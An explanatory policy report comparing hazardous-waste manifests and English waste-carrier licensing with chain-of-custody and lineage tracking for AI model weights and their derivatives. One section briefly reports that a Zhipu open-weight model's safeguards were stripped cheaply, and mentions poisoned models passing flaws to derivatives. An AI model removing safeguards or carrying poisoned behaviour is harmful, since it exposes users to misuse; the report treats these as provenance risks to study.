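# Chain-of-custody tracking for AI model weights and derivative models: what waste manifests and licensed carriers teach

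## What chain of custody means for waste and for model weights

Chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held a thing, when it changed hands and what each holder did to it. Police keep such records so that a court can trust that a blood sample in the laboratory came from the crime scene. Governments have required them for hazardous waste for more than forty years, and AI models are a recent candidate for them. In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees called for a standard on where models come from and for an AI bill of materials (a machine-readable list of the models, data and software in an AI system), as Smalley reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). How useful the waste rules are to anyone drafting such a standard depends on how closely a file of numbers resembles a drum of solvent, and the two are completely different in some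 respects.

### One shipment of waste

Suppose a furniture factory has filled twenty drums with spent solvent. The factory is the producer (American law says "generator"), the business whose activity creates the waste. It cannot treat the solvent itself, so it hires a carrier, a business that transports waste for others and needs a registration, licence or permit to do so. The carrier takes the drums to a receiving site, the permitted facility that accepts the waste and confirms its arrival.

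A document called a manifest travels with the drums. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Transportation prescribe the form. According to EPA's *Hazardous Waste Manifest System*, the form gives the type and quantity of the waste and instructions for handling it, with a signature line for every party. The factory and the carrier sign when the drums change hands, and the receiving site signs when they arrive. Each keeps a copy, and the receiving site then sends a signed copy back to the factory.

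That last copy matters most, because until it arrives the factory knows only that a truck left the yard. If it never arrives, the factory must file an exception report to tell the regulator that the shipment is unconfirmed. EPA, which calls the manifest a "chain-of-custody document" in a filing on the system's paperwork, reviews these reports along with reports of discrepancies and of waste that arrived without a manifest. The paperwork can therefore reveal a missing load without anyone having watched the truck, but only if somebody filled in a form at the start, so it can't reveal the loss of drums that the factory never declared.

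Most freight moves without a regulator reading the delivery notes because a buyer is waiting for it. If a load of copper goes missing, the person who paid for it complains within days. With waste, the factory pays to be rid of the drums, and nobody at the destination is waiting for them. Proper treatment costs money, so a carrier who has already collected the fee can keep more of it by dumping the drums in a field. The factory may not ask many questions about a cheap quote. The people harmed live near the field or drink from the well beside it, and they were never party to the contract. A returned copy of the manifest substitutes for the complaint a customer would have made.

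### What weights are, and how large

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Together with the model's code, they are enough to run it. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, defines them as "the learned parameters determining how models process information". In a language model, the code turns text into lists of numbers and multiplies these by large tables of weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training adjusts the tables to make those probabilities more accurate. The tables are then saved in ordinary files. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the files and sells only access to the model.

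The files are large but fairly easy to copy. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and its files total 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's note *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That is about four and a half bits per weight, so Moonshot must already store most of them at low precision. The files fit on a single external hard drive, and a one-gigabit connection could transfer them in about three and a half hours. Running the model is much harder than copying it. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* on a site for Dell's customers lists a data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible hardware. Someone can keep a copy for months, or pass it on, without ever owning a machine that could run it.

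### How one model becomes another

A derivative model is any model whose weights were computed from those of another model, called the base model. Four ways of making a derivative are common.

Fine-tuning means training the base model further on new data, such as a company's past customer-support conversations. If *W* is one of the base model's tables of weights, the fine-tuned model has *W* + Δ*W* in its place, where Δ*W* is the change from the new training. The fine-tuned model's files are as large as the base model's.

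An adapter achieves a similar result with far less to store. The developer leaves *W* alone and learns only the change, Δ*W*, in compressed form. In the common low-rank version, Δ*W* is the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is sixteen columns wide and *A* is sixteen rows deep, together they contain about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. The adapter file is useless without the base model, which the recipient has to get separately. This matters for custody because one party can pass on the modification without passing on the model.

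Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them entry by entry: α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂, with α between 0 and 1. The weight tables must have the same shape, and in practice merging works best when the models come from the same base. A merged model has at least two parents, so its lineage (the models it descends from) branches when traced back.

Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision. The usual procedure divides them into groups, picks a small set of permitted values for each group, and replaces every weight with the nearest permitted value. One example is *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a quantised Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share model files. Its maker spaces the permitted values unevenly, fits them to each group, and uses groups of 512 weights in most of the quantised layers. At two and a half bits per weight, 2.8 trillion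 weights would take up a little under 0.9 terabytes. A good quantised copy behaves much like the original, but its files have different contents throughout, so a check for identical files would not link the two.

Developers also apply these steps one after another. TechRepublic's *Cisco Introduces Model Provenance Kit to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Security* describes layers of derivatives, each of which may inherit weaknesses, hidden dependencies and licence obligations from the one before.

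A distilled model is different, though the two are easy to confuse because both owe their abilities to an earlier model. Its developer puts questions to a stronger model and trains the new one on the answers, without a copy of the stronger model's weights. In April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security announced an investigation, citing growing concern about "unauthorized model distillation" by Chinese companies (*Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). In the resulting report, published that November, the committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party say that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models. Even if this is right, a perfect custody record for the American weights would not show it, because the developers collected text and the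 weights stayed where they were.

A model can be both a derivative of one model and a distillation of another. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek took open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta and trained them further on outputs of its own larger model, R1. Each resulting model therefore has two origins, but only the Alibaba or Meta model supplied weights.

### Holding and descent

"Tracking model weights" can therefore mean two different jobs, knowing who holds copies of given weights and knowing which models descend from them. Tracking the solvent is almost entirely a matter of knowing who holds it, since a drum is in one place at a time and does not produce more drums.

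A list of holders and a family tree record different things. Suppose a developer licenses its weights to a hospital and a bank. The bank fine-tunes its copy and gives the result to a contractor, who quantises it and installs it for three clients. A complete list of outside holders of the developer's weights includes only the hospital and the bank, because the contractor and the clients never had those files. A complete family tree includes the bank's fine-tune and the contractor's quantised version, but not the three clients running the quantised version. If the developer discovers a dangerous fault, it needs the tree to learn which models may have the fault, and then a list of holders for every model in the tree.

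The two jobs also rely on different evidence. Copies of a file are identical, so an investigator who finds one cannot tell from the weights how many others exist or who supplied it, unless the developer marked each recipient's copy differently. Tracking who has held a copy therefore depends on records made at the time, much as it does with drums of waste.

A model's descent is easier to establish, because a derivative usually keeps traces of its base. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes new methods for determining whether one model was fine-tuned from another, even if the developer embedded no identifying mark. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) divides the task into two questions, "What model is this?" and "What modifications has it undergone since its original release?", and cites work that reconstructed a family tree of models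 from weights alone.

The second question is much harder than the first. With ordinary software, a sceptic can in principle rerun the build and regenerate the log. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that this fails for training, where chance variation between runs makes the original record "the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint came to be" (a checkpoint is a saved set of weights). A test may well identify a model's parent, but it will not recover the list of fine-tuning data or the settings if nobody wrote them down.

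### Why anyone would want to track them

Recall is the reason closest to ordinary product safety. A carmaker that finds a bad brake line writes to the owners and repairs the cars. A developer that finds a serious flaw in a model might manage something similar if it has licensed the weights to a few named customers. A recall of open weights would probably fail. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that nobody can revoke a release once it has happened, and attention moves to watching the variants that others make. The developer could at most warn people, and it would need to know who they are to do that.

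Inherited vulnerabilities are a reason to track a model's descent in particular. Cisco, the network-equipment company, gives the example of a business that deploys a poisoned model, one that an attacker has tampered with so that it misbehaves. Any chatbot or agent the business builds on the model inherits the weakness, and without a known lineage the business can't easily trace an incident to its cause or find the other affected models. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes the same difficulty for investigators, since the fault might lie in the model itself, a related model, the parent or the fine-tuning. Cisco has a tool to promote, but the reasoning seems right.

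Licence terms can give a company a financial reason to hide that its model is a derivative. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, which Willison quotes, covers "any derivative works" as well as the model. A company must prominently display the name "Kimi K2" if it uses the model or a derivative in a product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Under the stricter Kimi K3 licence, a business that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model or its derivatives commercially if its revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot can enforce either clause against a company using a derivative only if it finds out that the company's model is one.

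Export controls raise questions of both custody and descent. A government that restricts the transfer of weights abroad wants to know who holds them, just as a waste regulator wants to know who holds the waste. A domestic business may be more concerned with which model its own derives from. Help Net Security mentions the legal complications that can follow if that earlier model was trained in a jurisdiction under export controls.

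Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into a computer network, but these refusals come from the weights, so changing the weights can change them. The House committees' report gives the example of an open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer on the US Commerce Department's list of restricted companies. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report says that the model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, at an estimated cost of $4,400. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date.

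The chairmen use this finding in a case against Chinese models. But they attribute the low cost to the weights being public, which is equally true of an American open-weight model. Also, only one person has to pay the $4,400. That person can then rename the stripped version and upload it for free, and a safety test of the original reveals very little about it. With a reliable record of descent, the next user would at least know that the file is an altered Zhipu model. But only the person who made the file could easily write that record, and they have little reason to, just as a carrier that dumps drums in a field has little reason to record where it left them.

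## The American hazardous waste manifest, from paper forms to e-Manifest

The manifest became mandatory across the United States in November 1980, under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976. The law allows companies to treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste only at approved sites, and Congress wanted the manifest to show that each load had reached one. Auditors have examined the system several times since, and they describe it as a fairly good record of what law-abiding companies do with their waste but a poor way to catch companies that break the law.

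### What each step can catch

Before a factory can ship hazardous waste, the factory, its carrier and the receiving site each need an identification number from EPA. The numbers go on every manifest, so a regulator can look up what a site has sent or received. But only companies that applied have numbers. Each number is also tied to an address, so a business that moves needs a new one, and many businesses did not realise this. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Manifesting Requirements on Hazardous Waste Generators*, a mid-1990s audit by the agency's internal watchdog, mentions inspectors who visited a listed waste facility and found an ice cream stand.

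Once the factory and the carrier have signed the form, a named company has the waste and can't easily deny it. But nobody has checked how much waste the factory really had. If it has twenty drums and declares twelve, the paperwork will be in order for those twelve and won't show the other eight. Officials in four states told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that verifying producers' figures was impractical. An Illinois official explains in GAO's *Illegal Disposal Of Hazardous Waste* (February 1985) that it would mean watching the production line 24 hours a day and weighing whatever went in and came out. EPA commented on the draft that records on high-volume production lines are usually no better than 70 per cent accurate, so a factory wouldn't need to falsify them to hide waste.

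When the truck arrives, the receiving site compares the load with the manifest. It files a discrepancy report if the type or quantity differs significantly, and an unmanifested waste report if there is no manifest. This can expose a carrier that dumped six of twenty drums on the way, but not one that dumped all twenty and never arrived, because the site has no load to check. The EPA Office of Inspector General also found that a site could sign for a load, test it afterwards and then reject it, so a signed manifest showed that the waste had arrived but not that the site had kept it.

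A producer should discover that a load never arrived when the signed copy fails to come back. Under the original rules, a producer of at least 1,000 kilograms a month had to start enquiring after 35 days without a copy and file an exception report after 45. EPA's rule *Integrating e-Manifest With Hazardous Waste Exports and Other Manifest-Related Reports* (2024) lengthened these limits to 45 and 60 days, counted from the day the first carrier accepted the waste. Since 1 December 2025, producers have been able to file the report electronically. States are still adopting the changes. The Hawaii Department of Health's *Summary list of proposed changes* (2026) lists the new timelines among the federal rules that Hawaii took to a public hearing that August. The extra time spares producers from reporting loads whose paperwork is merely slow, but it also means the regulator may not learn for up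 to two months that a carrier has dumped a load.

The chain of custody can break without any dishonesty. In the 1990s carriers routinely pooled waste from several factories in one tanker. If the mixture needed a new description, the carrier wrote a new manifest, which did not have to mention the old ones. Each factory got its signed form back and could not trace its waste any further, although it remained legally liable for it. Much the same happened when a site rejected a load after signing, or burned the waste and sent the ash elsewhere. The EPA Office of Inspector General recommended that every new manifest cite the number of the original. Merged and fine-tuned models have the same problem, because whoever makes the new file decides whether to name the models it came from.

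### What GAO found in 1985

GAO wanted to know whether the manifest had helped authorities catch anyone disposing of waste illegally. It chose California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which together had about a quarter of the country's waste producers, carriers and treatment sites. It asked for every case of illegal disposal since December 1980 in which the authorities had brought charges by the end of 1983. In California it looked only at Los Angeles County, but that county had 24 of the 36 cases, while Massachusetts had none.

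Tips led the authorities to 34 of the 36 cases, and an inspector came across the other two while following up complaints about somebody else. Manifests and routine inspections led to none of them. Sixteen of the tips came from members of the public, thirteen from police officers, road crews and other public employees, and five from people who worked or had worked at the firm involved.

Twenty-seven of the cases were against producers, and nineteen of those producers had stayed outside the system by never telling EPA or their state that they produced hazardous waste. One metal-recovery firm, with no identification number and no manifest, dumped sixty drums of cyanide waste in a national forest, and the authorities learned of it from an employee. A weed-control company dumped sixty drums into a ravine on its own land, where a hiker found them.

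The other nine cases were against carriers, and two of the nine involved forged manifests. In this kind of fraud, a factory pays the carrier a single price for transport and disposal and trusts it to pay the receiving site. The carrier signs for the drums, dumps them, forges the receiving site's signature and sends that copy of the manifest back to the factory. The factory sees that it matches its own copy and files both. It doesn't send an exception report because, as far as it knows, nothing has gone wrong.

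A carrier that forges a manifest keeps the disposal fee. The files did not give the amount for either forgery, but in another of GAO's cases a carrier saved more than $7,000, or about $90 a barrel, by dumping 78 barrels. By the time GAO finished, one of the two forgers had been convicted of forgery and illegal disposal, and the other case was still open. The manifest did not help expose either forgery. A citizen's tip led to one carrier, and investigators found the other by tracing abandoned barrels back to the factory.

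In February 1980, before the system began, EPA was considering a rule that would require producers to notify the receiving site in advance, so that the site would know to expect a truck. It dropped the idea because it assumed that most producers would deal with receiving sites directly. But when GAO asked the largest commercial site in each of the four states, it found that at three of them, between 45 and 60 per cent of the producers were paying an independent carrier for both transport and disposal. GAO pointed out that advance notice would make forgery harder and that separate payments for transport and disposal would stop the disposal fee from passing through the carrier, but it recommended neither.

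Exception reports should at least have caught carriers who did not forge any paperwork. The four states had received 26 of them over one to two and a half years, while their producers were filling in roughly 152,000 manifests a year. California could not say what had happened to its two reports. State inspectors thought that 10 to 50 per cent of producers never compared the returned copies with their own. EPA suggested another reason for the low number of reports, which seems plausible: producers did not want to report a cheap carrier, and small producers often had trouble finding any carrier.

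Three of the states had tried to do the comparison themselves, using a computer to match the copies that producers and receiving sites each sent in. After eleven months, California had received about 121,000 manifests. About 31,000 had no match, and another 39,000 were too incomplete or garbled to process. Illinois, which had a longer-running system, had got down to about 1,200 exceptions a year out of roughly 300,000 manifests. In both states most of the exceptions were paperwork errors, and no state could name a dumping case that its computer had found. A dumped load and a clerk's mistake look the same in such a system, and there were far too many mistakes for the staff to investigate them all.

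Routine inspections did no better, because inspectors were checking procedural matters such as labels, containers and whether forms were complete. They also had no reason to visit the nineteen producers that had never registered.

This evidence against the manifest is weaker than it may appear. The sample contains only people who got caught, two-thirds of them in a county with 22 full-time staff on the job. It leaves out any carrier that delivered its load because it feared a missing copy would be noticed. The mechanism can also work, since an exception report contributed to a case in which a carrier was charged in Illinois in February 1984, just after GAO's cut-off. GAO concluded that the manifest may deter illegal disposal but had not detected it, and that tips and dedicated investigators were better suited to finding determined offenders.

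Of the 36 cases, 28 had finished, and the authorities had won all 28. Fines ranged from $250 to $100,000 and prison sentences from 20 days to seven years. In one Los Angeles case, a vice-president got 120 days in jail, and the company had to pay a $75,000 fine, pay $250,000 in damages and advertise its offence in the *Wall Street Journal*. A $250 fine would hardly deter anyone who stood to save $7,000, and prosecutors thought jail was a better deterrent.

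### Small producers

The federal rules at first exempted any business that produced less than 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month. In 1984 Congress told EPA to extend the rules by March 1986 to businesses producing more than 100 kilograms a month. Businesses below that threshold mostly still need no manifest. The 2026 proposal to abolish paper forms would cover them only for "episodic events", such as a one-off clear-out, and EPA (2026) said in a webinar that nothing would change for waste that now travels without a manifest.

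Regulators knew the large producers fairly well even in the early 1980s. According to GAO, Illinois checked 1,200 companies in likely industries that were missing from EPA's list and found only two that belonged on it. Los Angeles County looked for smaller producers by searching unemployment-insurance records by industry, and eventually licensed about 14,000 waste producers. Half of the first 10,000 it inspected had no identification number. County staff thought most of these were small, and many would have been subject only to state law, but they were producing hazardous waste and no regulator had known about them.

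Small producers also seem to break the rules more often. The EPA Office of Inspector General cites two RAND Corporation reports that found this, and suggests it is because the rules are complicated and a few buckets are easy to hide. In one case, an employee of the company East Chem left 25 buckets of hazardous waste in a bin behind an apartment building. Maintenance workers noticed them only because the employee had forgotten the company president's instruction to put them in plastic bags. In Florida, two nine-year-old boys climbed into a rubbish container where a company had routinely dumped toluene, a solvent, and died from the fumes.

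A threshold by weight spares thousands of businesses much paperwork, but it is based on the amount of waste rather than the harm it can do. A register of model weights with a size or spending threshold would have the same weakness. It would exempt hobbyists, but also anyone who strips the safeguards from a large model for a few thousand dollars.

### From paper to a database

For decades, EPA did not receive routine manifests. Companies kept their copies, and only some states collected any. Congress ordered a national electronic system in 2012, and EPA launched e-Manifest in June 2018. Receiving sites must submit every manifest and pay a fee for each one, but EPA let everyone keep using paper. People still sign a paper form for nearly every shipment, and the receiving site later sends in a scan or has someone type the contents into a data file.

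Even half-electronic, the system partly closes the gap that the forgers used. Under the 2024 rule, all but the smallest producers have to register, and a registered producer can look up the final manifest in e-Manifest without waiting for the post. Because the receiving site submits that manifest itself, a carrier that faked a signature on paper would also have to get the form into the database in the site's name, which should be much harder. Producers still have to check the manifest, though, and many failed to do so in the 1980s.

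However, the data contain many errors. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's e-Manifest System* (2026) found that fewer than 0.5 per cent of manifests were electronic in each year from 2019 to 2024. EPA's goal had been 75 per cent by 2022, according to the office's *Independent Audit of the EPA's Fiscal Years 2024 and 2023 Hazardous Waste* (2026). People therefore copy nearly all the data from paper, which introduces errors. About 40 per cent of the roughly 356,000 different producer identification numbers on manifests from 2022 to 2024 were invalid, as were about half of the 1,300 numbers for receiving sites.

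However, Waste Dive, a trade publication, reported from the full evaluation that the invalid producer numbers accounted for just 1 per cent of the tonnage, and the invalid receiving-site numbers for less than that. The 40 per cent is a share of distinct numbers, so a mistyped number that appears once counts as much as the number of a refinery that ships every week. Many of the bad entries belong to very small producers, and EPA (2022) had already found manifests on which someone had entered "VSQG", short for very small quantity generator, instead of a number. The identification numbers are therefore mostly fine for following the bulk of the country's hazardous waste, but not much use for finding out what small producers do.

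Errors in quantities are a more serious problem. The EPA Office of Inspector General found 800 manifests that listed more than 1,000 tons, which no shipping container can hold, and four that listed close to a million tons. Typically, someone had misplaced a decimal point or chosen the wrong unit. Entering tons instead of pounds multiplies a shipment by 2,000. Those four manifests alone would add nearly four million tons to the national total. By comparison, American companies reported shipping 12.7 million tons of hazardous waste off site in all of 1991. Unless the auditors removed these entries first, the 1 per cent figure is only approximate.

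EPA has started to address errors in manifests. The system now flags a quantity that exceeds the container's capacity, and the 2024 rule gives companies 30 days to correct an error once a regulator asks. But as of May 2025 EPA had not authorised any state to apply that rule, so only EPA could request corrections under it.

### Why the paper persists

Companies have had practical reasons to stay with paper. An EPA briefing lists identity checks and two-factor authentication, problems with internet access, and the work of connecting e-Manifest to company software. Even with an electronic manifest, transport rules require the driver to carry a printed copy in case of an accident.

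To make signing easier, EPA has since 2023 allowed an employee in an office to sign for colleagues in the field up to 24 hours after they receive the waste, provided the signature comes before the next handover. This weakens the record a little, because the person signing may never have seen the drums and is relying on what somebody said over the phone.

In October 2024 EPA went further and required electronic manifests for waste from the cleanups that it leads itself. *Tracking manifest submissions provides information about early adopters of electronic manifests*, a study by the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences, covers 4,484,661 manifests from January 2023 to April 2025. At EPA-led cleanups the electronic share rose from under 1 per cent to about 15 per cent by April 2025. For other waste it barely moved, even at receiving sites that also took waste from EPA-led cleanups. Of more than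 1,100 receiving sites that had never used an electronic manifest, 11 started. The study did not assign sites at random, but the timing leaves little doubt that the order caused the increase. Six months after the order, about 85 per cent of shipments from EPA-led cleanups still did not comply.

The same evaluation gives mixed evidence on whether electronic forms improve the data. Over the whole period, companies corrected 6.0 per cent of electronic manifests and 7.7 per cent of the others, but the rate for electronic manifests rose to 20 per cent between November 2024 and April 2025. A correction means that someone noticed an error, so a higher rate could reflect more mistakes or more careful checking. New users learning the system could explain the rise, but the evaluation does not establish the cause.

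### The proposal to end paper manifests

In March 2026 EPA proposed to make the switch from paper compulsory. The *Paper Manifest Sunset Rule; Modification of the Hazardous Waste Manifest Regulations* (2026) would end the use of paper manifests 24 months after the final rule, except during system outages. A hybrid form, which the producer signs on a printout and everyone else signs electronically, would remain valid. EPA expects the change to save $26.4 million to $28.5 million a year. The agency's advisory board supports an end date but has asked for a longer timetable that depends on whether companies are ready.

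According to Waste Dive, the Environmental Technology Council, which represents large waste companies, objects that Congress never authorised a compulsory, fully paperless system or a ban on scanned forms, and it expects the costs to exceed EPA's estimate. Its members have already paid for software upgrades, from $1 million for a small operator to $3.85 million for a large one. It also thinks small producers and carriers with poor internet connections would struggle.

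Two environmental groups, Earthjustice and California Communities Against Toxics, support the change and want it to go further. The public now waits 90 days to see manifest data, and companies get 30 days to correct mistakes. The groups regard both delays as leftovers from the paper system. They still want drivers to keep a paper backup for emergency crews. They warned EPA not to expect a smooth transition, since most of the industry has never used an electronic manifest.

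The case for the rule seems strong on transcription errors, because nobody would have to retype the forms. The rule would do nothing about waste that never gets a manifest. The industry's point about small producers deserves more weight than its legal argument, because these businesses are the most likely to drop out if compliance gets harder. A more complete record also creates a security risk. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2018) warned that a breach of e-Manifest could help terrorists or other criminals, and a list of who holds powerful model weights would be at least as attractive to a thief.

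There is no final rule yet. EPA was still reviewing comments in August 2026, and its agenda pointed to a decision in January 2027.

### Whether the manifest reduces dumping

The clearest success of e-Manifest is that regulators can now see where hazardous waste moves across the whole country, which nobody could do before 2018. The Office of Evaluation Sciences counted 1,192 receiving sites and found that 48 per cent of the pairings between a producer and a receiving site involved a single shipment. Some of those one-off pairings may be typing errors, since the data contain many invalid numbers. According to the EPA briefing, states and companies value having the records in one place but complain about the mistakes in them.

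Nobody seems to have measured how much dumping the manifest has prevented. There was no reliable count from before 1980 to compare with, and the estimates that GAO collected in the early 1980s vary widely. One EPA consultant asked producers in 41 cities to name others they believed were dumping, and estimated that one producer in seven was doing so. An Illinois official guessed 1 or 2 per cent. The consultant warned against applying the survey to the whole country, and rightly, since it relied on what companies believed about other companies.

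The closest thing to a measurement concerns used oil, which federal law mostly handles outside the manifest. In *Midnight Dumping*, the economist Hilary Sigman (1998) used a national database of spills and other releases to model how often oil dumping was reported under different conditions. Dumping rose with the cost of legal disposal and fell with the threat of enforcement. Bans on the legal disposal of used oil, which meant owners had to pay for recycling or reuse, significantly increased dumping. The data include only reported dumping, and oil is easier to pour down a drain than most industrial waste, but the result fits the incentives in GAO's forgery cases. If it holds for hazardous waste generally, a manifest reduces dumping to the extent that it makes offenders expect to get caught, and any cost it adds to legal disposal encourages dumping.

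How likely offenders are to get caught depends heavily on inspections. EPA expects inspectors to visit 20 per cent of the large producers in each state every year, which should cover all of them in five years, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026). E&E News' *Watchdog* reports that inspectors visited 5,499 of 6,827 (81 per cent) between 2020 and 2024 and found violations at 4,661, about 85 per cent of the sites visited. A violation can be as minor as a missing identification number on a manifest. The 6,827 include only producers that regulators already knew about.

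## Licensing waste carriers in England

England uses documents similar to the American manifest, but it also tries to control who may carry waste, whether ordinary rubbish or hazardous waste. According to the government's policy paper *Digital waste tracking service*, the UK has about 12,000 operators of waste sites and about 300,000 registered carriers, brokers and dealers.

### The duty of care and the transfer note

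Under the Environmental Protection Act 1990, any business that produces or handles waste has a duty of care. It must take all reasonable measures to see that others manage the waste correctly and must complete the required records, according to *Digital waste tracking*, NetRegs' guidance for businesses in Northern Ireland and Scotland. A restaurant owner handing over rubbish should therefore check that the carrier is registered, describe the waste accurately and keep a record of the transfer.

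That record is the waste transfer note, which describes the waste and names the business giving it up and the one taking it. Both businesses sign the note and keep a copy. Hazardous waste travels with a fuller consignment note, which is closer to the American manifest. For ordinary waste, nobody has to send the restaurant a copy when the load reaches its destination, and the restaurant has no deadline to track or exception report to file.

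No one routinely collects the transfer notes, either. Mary Creagh, then a minister at the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), told MPs in June 2026 that regulators usually have to serve a legal notice to see an individual record (Westminster Brief, *Draft Digital Waste Tracking (England) Regulations 2026*). In the same debate, she complained of operators who think "muck" is an accurate description of waste. Phil Davies, who manages the Joint Unit for Waste Crime, a small team within England's waste regulator, the Environment Agency, told peers that investigators spend "hundreds upon hundreds of hours" on altered notes (House of Lords Environment and Climate Change Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

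### A register with few checks

Anyone who transports waste as a business must register with the Environment Agency. Brokers, who arrange disposal for other people, and dealers, who buy and sell waste, must also register. Registration involves no background checks, according to *Serious and organised waste crime* (2025), the same committee's letter to the Environment Secretary.

Creagh told the committee that a dead dog called Oscar had been registered as a carrier. The letter repeats this example without saying who registered him, and also cites a December 2021 *Guardian* column by George Monbiot headlined "my dead goldfish is now a registered waste disposer". Two cases are too few to estimate how many entries are false, but they suggest that nobody checked whether applicants existed. If so, a convicted dumper could presumably have registered under any name.

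The register is public, so customers can look up a carrier. But in the comments under the Environment Agency's *Register as a waste carrier broker or dealer at GOV.UK* (2025), someone asked how to check a carrier from only a lorry's number plate. The Agency replied that they should ring its hotline if the vehicle showed no business name and they suspected illegal activity. Even when a customer finds the carrier on the register, the registration number is mostly just evidence that someone completed a form.

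### Hoad's Wood and the landfill tax

The committee held its inquiry in September and October 2025 and concluded that criminality was "endemic" in the waste sector. Its worst example was Hoad's Wood in Kent, a legally protected habitat designated as a Site of Special Scientific Interest. In 2020 somebody cleared several acres of trees there, and by 2023 lorries had dumped more than 30,000 tonnes of household and construction waste. Earl Russell, a member of the committee, said that 20 to 30 lorries a day were arriving at the peak, some from hundreds of miles away.

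Local people complained to the council, the police and the Environment Agency. Matthew Scott, Kent's police and crime commissioner, described a "merry-go-round" in which each body told callers to try another. The Agency did not obtain an order restricting the site until January 2024, and police arrested three men in February 2025. The clean-up may cost taxpayers £15 million, or about £500 a tonne. Creagh partly blamed the delay on confusion over who owned the land, which had been sold in many small plots. Anna Willetts, a solicitor who gave evidence for the UK Environmental Law Association, replied that the Agency can close a site without knowing who owns it.

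The authorities already knew that lorries were filling a protected wood with rubbish in daylight. Better records might have helped investigators work out whose waste it was, but would have added little else. The Agency told the committee about six other illegal sites at least as large.

Misdescribing waste to reduce landfill tax is a less visible way to cheat. When the committee reported, the tax was £126.05 a tonne on most waste but only £4.05 on inert material such as rock and soil, so describing a tonne of mixed rubbish as soil saved £122. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, estimates that about £150 million of the tax, 22 per cent of what is due, goes unpaid. No court has ever convicted anyone of landfill tax fraud, and the committee said that the offence had been "effectively decriminalised".

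HMRC has a reasonable case for relying on civil interventions. Richard Las, its chief investigation officer, told the committee that they had brought in roughly £316 million extra in the previous year. His investigators had pursued 36 operators for missing returns and payments, and 35 had since complied (the other went into liquidation). A government that wants the money may well prefer this to years in court. But if operators who are caught usually just get a bill, cheating can still be worth the risk. Civil assessments also work best on businesses that HMRC already knows about.

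### Where the 38 million tonnes comes from

The committee's headline figure is that over 38 million tonnes of waste are handled illegally each year, at some point between producer and disposal. This figure is based on opinions collected in the National Waste Crime Survey, which the Environment Agency has run every two years since 2021. In 2025, the waste companies, farmers and landowners surveyed believed that about 20 per cent of waste was illegally managed, up from about 18 per cent in 2023.

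The tonnage appears to be this percentage multiplied by a national total. Steve Molyneux, the Agency's deputy director for waste regulation, told the committee that 18 per cent meant 34 million tonnes. That implies a total of about 190 million tonnes, 20 per cent of which is 38 million. But he also said the UK produces more than 220 million tonnes a year, and 34 million would be only 15 per cent of that. The lower total may cover England alone.

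The percentage is the weaker of the two numbers, because a waste company sees little of what its rivals do. Respondents might guess too high if they are honest firms that keep losing work to suspiciously cheap quotes, or too low if they are farmers who have never found rubbish in a field. When Lord Trees asked Molyneux how the Agency could know the quantity of something it didn't know about, Molyneux called this "an age-old question". Trees suggested subtracting the waste that passes through legal sites from the total that businesses and households produce. That would be a better method, but it needs reliable production figures, which can't be obtained from paper notes in filing cabinets.

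The category is also broad, so not all of the 38 million tonnes was dumped. A load counts if a carrier collects it properly but a later holder exports it illegally, and Molyneux could not separate deliberate crime from honest mistakes.

About three-quarters of survey respondents who had noticed an incident had reported the most recent one to someone. Of these respondents, 59 per cent had told their local authority, 27 per cent the Environment Agency and 21 per cent the police, while 23 per cent had told nobody. Molyneux told the committee that people may report only about 27 per cent of waste crime. This widely repeated figure is also misleading, because it counts only reports to the Environment Agency. The survey results fit Hoad's Wood, where the authorities received plenty of reports but no authority took charge.

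### When dumping pays

Suppose that a carrier saves *s* pounds by dumping a load, that the chance of punishment is *p*, and that the penalty is *F* pounds. If the carrier cares only about money, dumping pays whenever

*s* > *p* × *F*.

Donald Macphail of the waste company Veolia told the committee that dumping one articulated lorry load can avoid £2,500 in costs. That is about the standard landfill tax on 20 tonnes, so it may be an underestimate, since landfills also charge their own fee. If the chance of punishment is 1 per cent, the penalty must exceed £250,000 per load (£2,500 ÷ 0.01) to make dumping unprofitable.

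The 1 per cent is an assumption, but judging by the Agency's figures it seems to be the right order of magnitude. In the three years to March 2025 the Agency received over 24,000 reports of waste crime, opened 320 criminal investigations and recorded 156 prosecutions. That is about 0.6 prosecutions per hundred reports, which would raise the necessary penalty to around £400,000. The real chance could be lower, because many incidents are never reported to the Agency. It could also be higher, because several reports may concern one site, 210 of the investigations were still open, and a gang that dumps hundreds of loads could be seen dumping any one of them.

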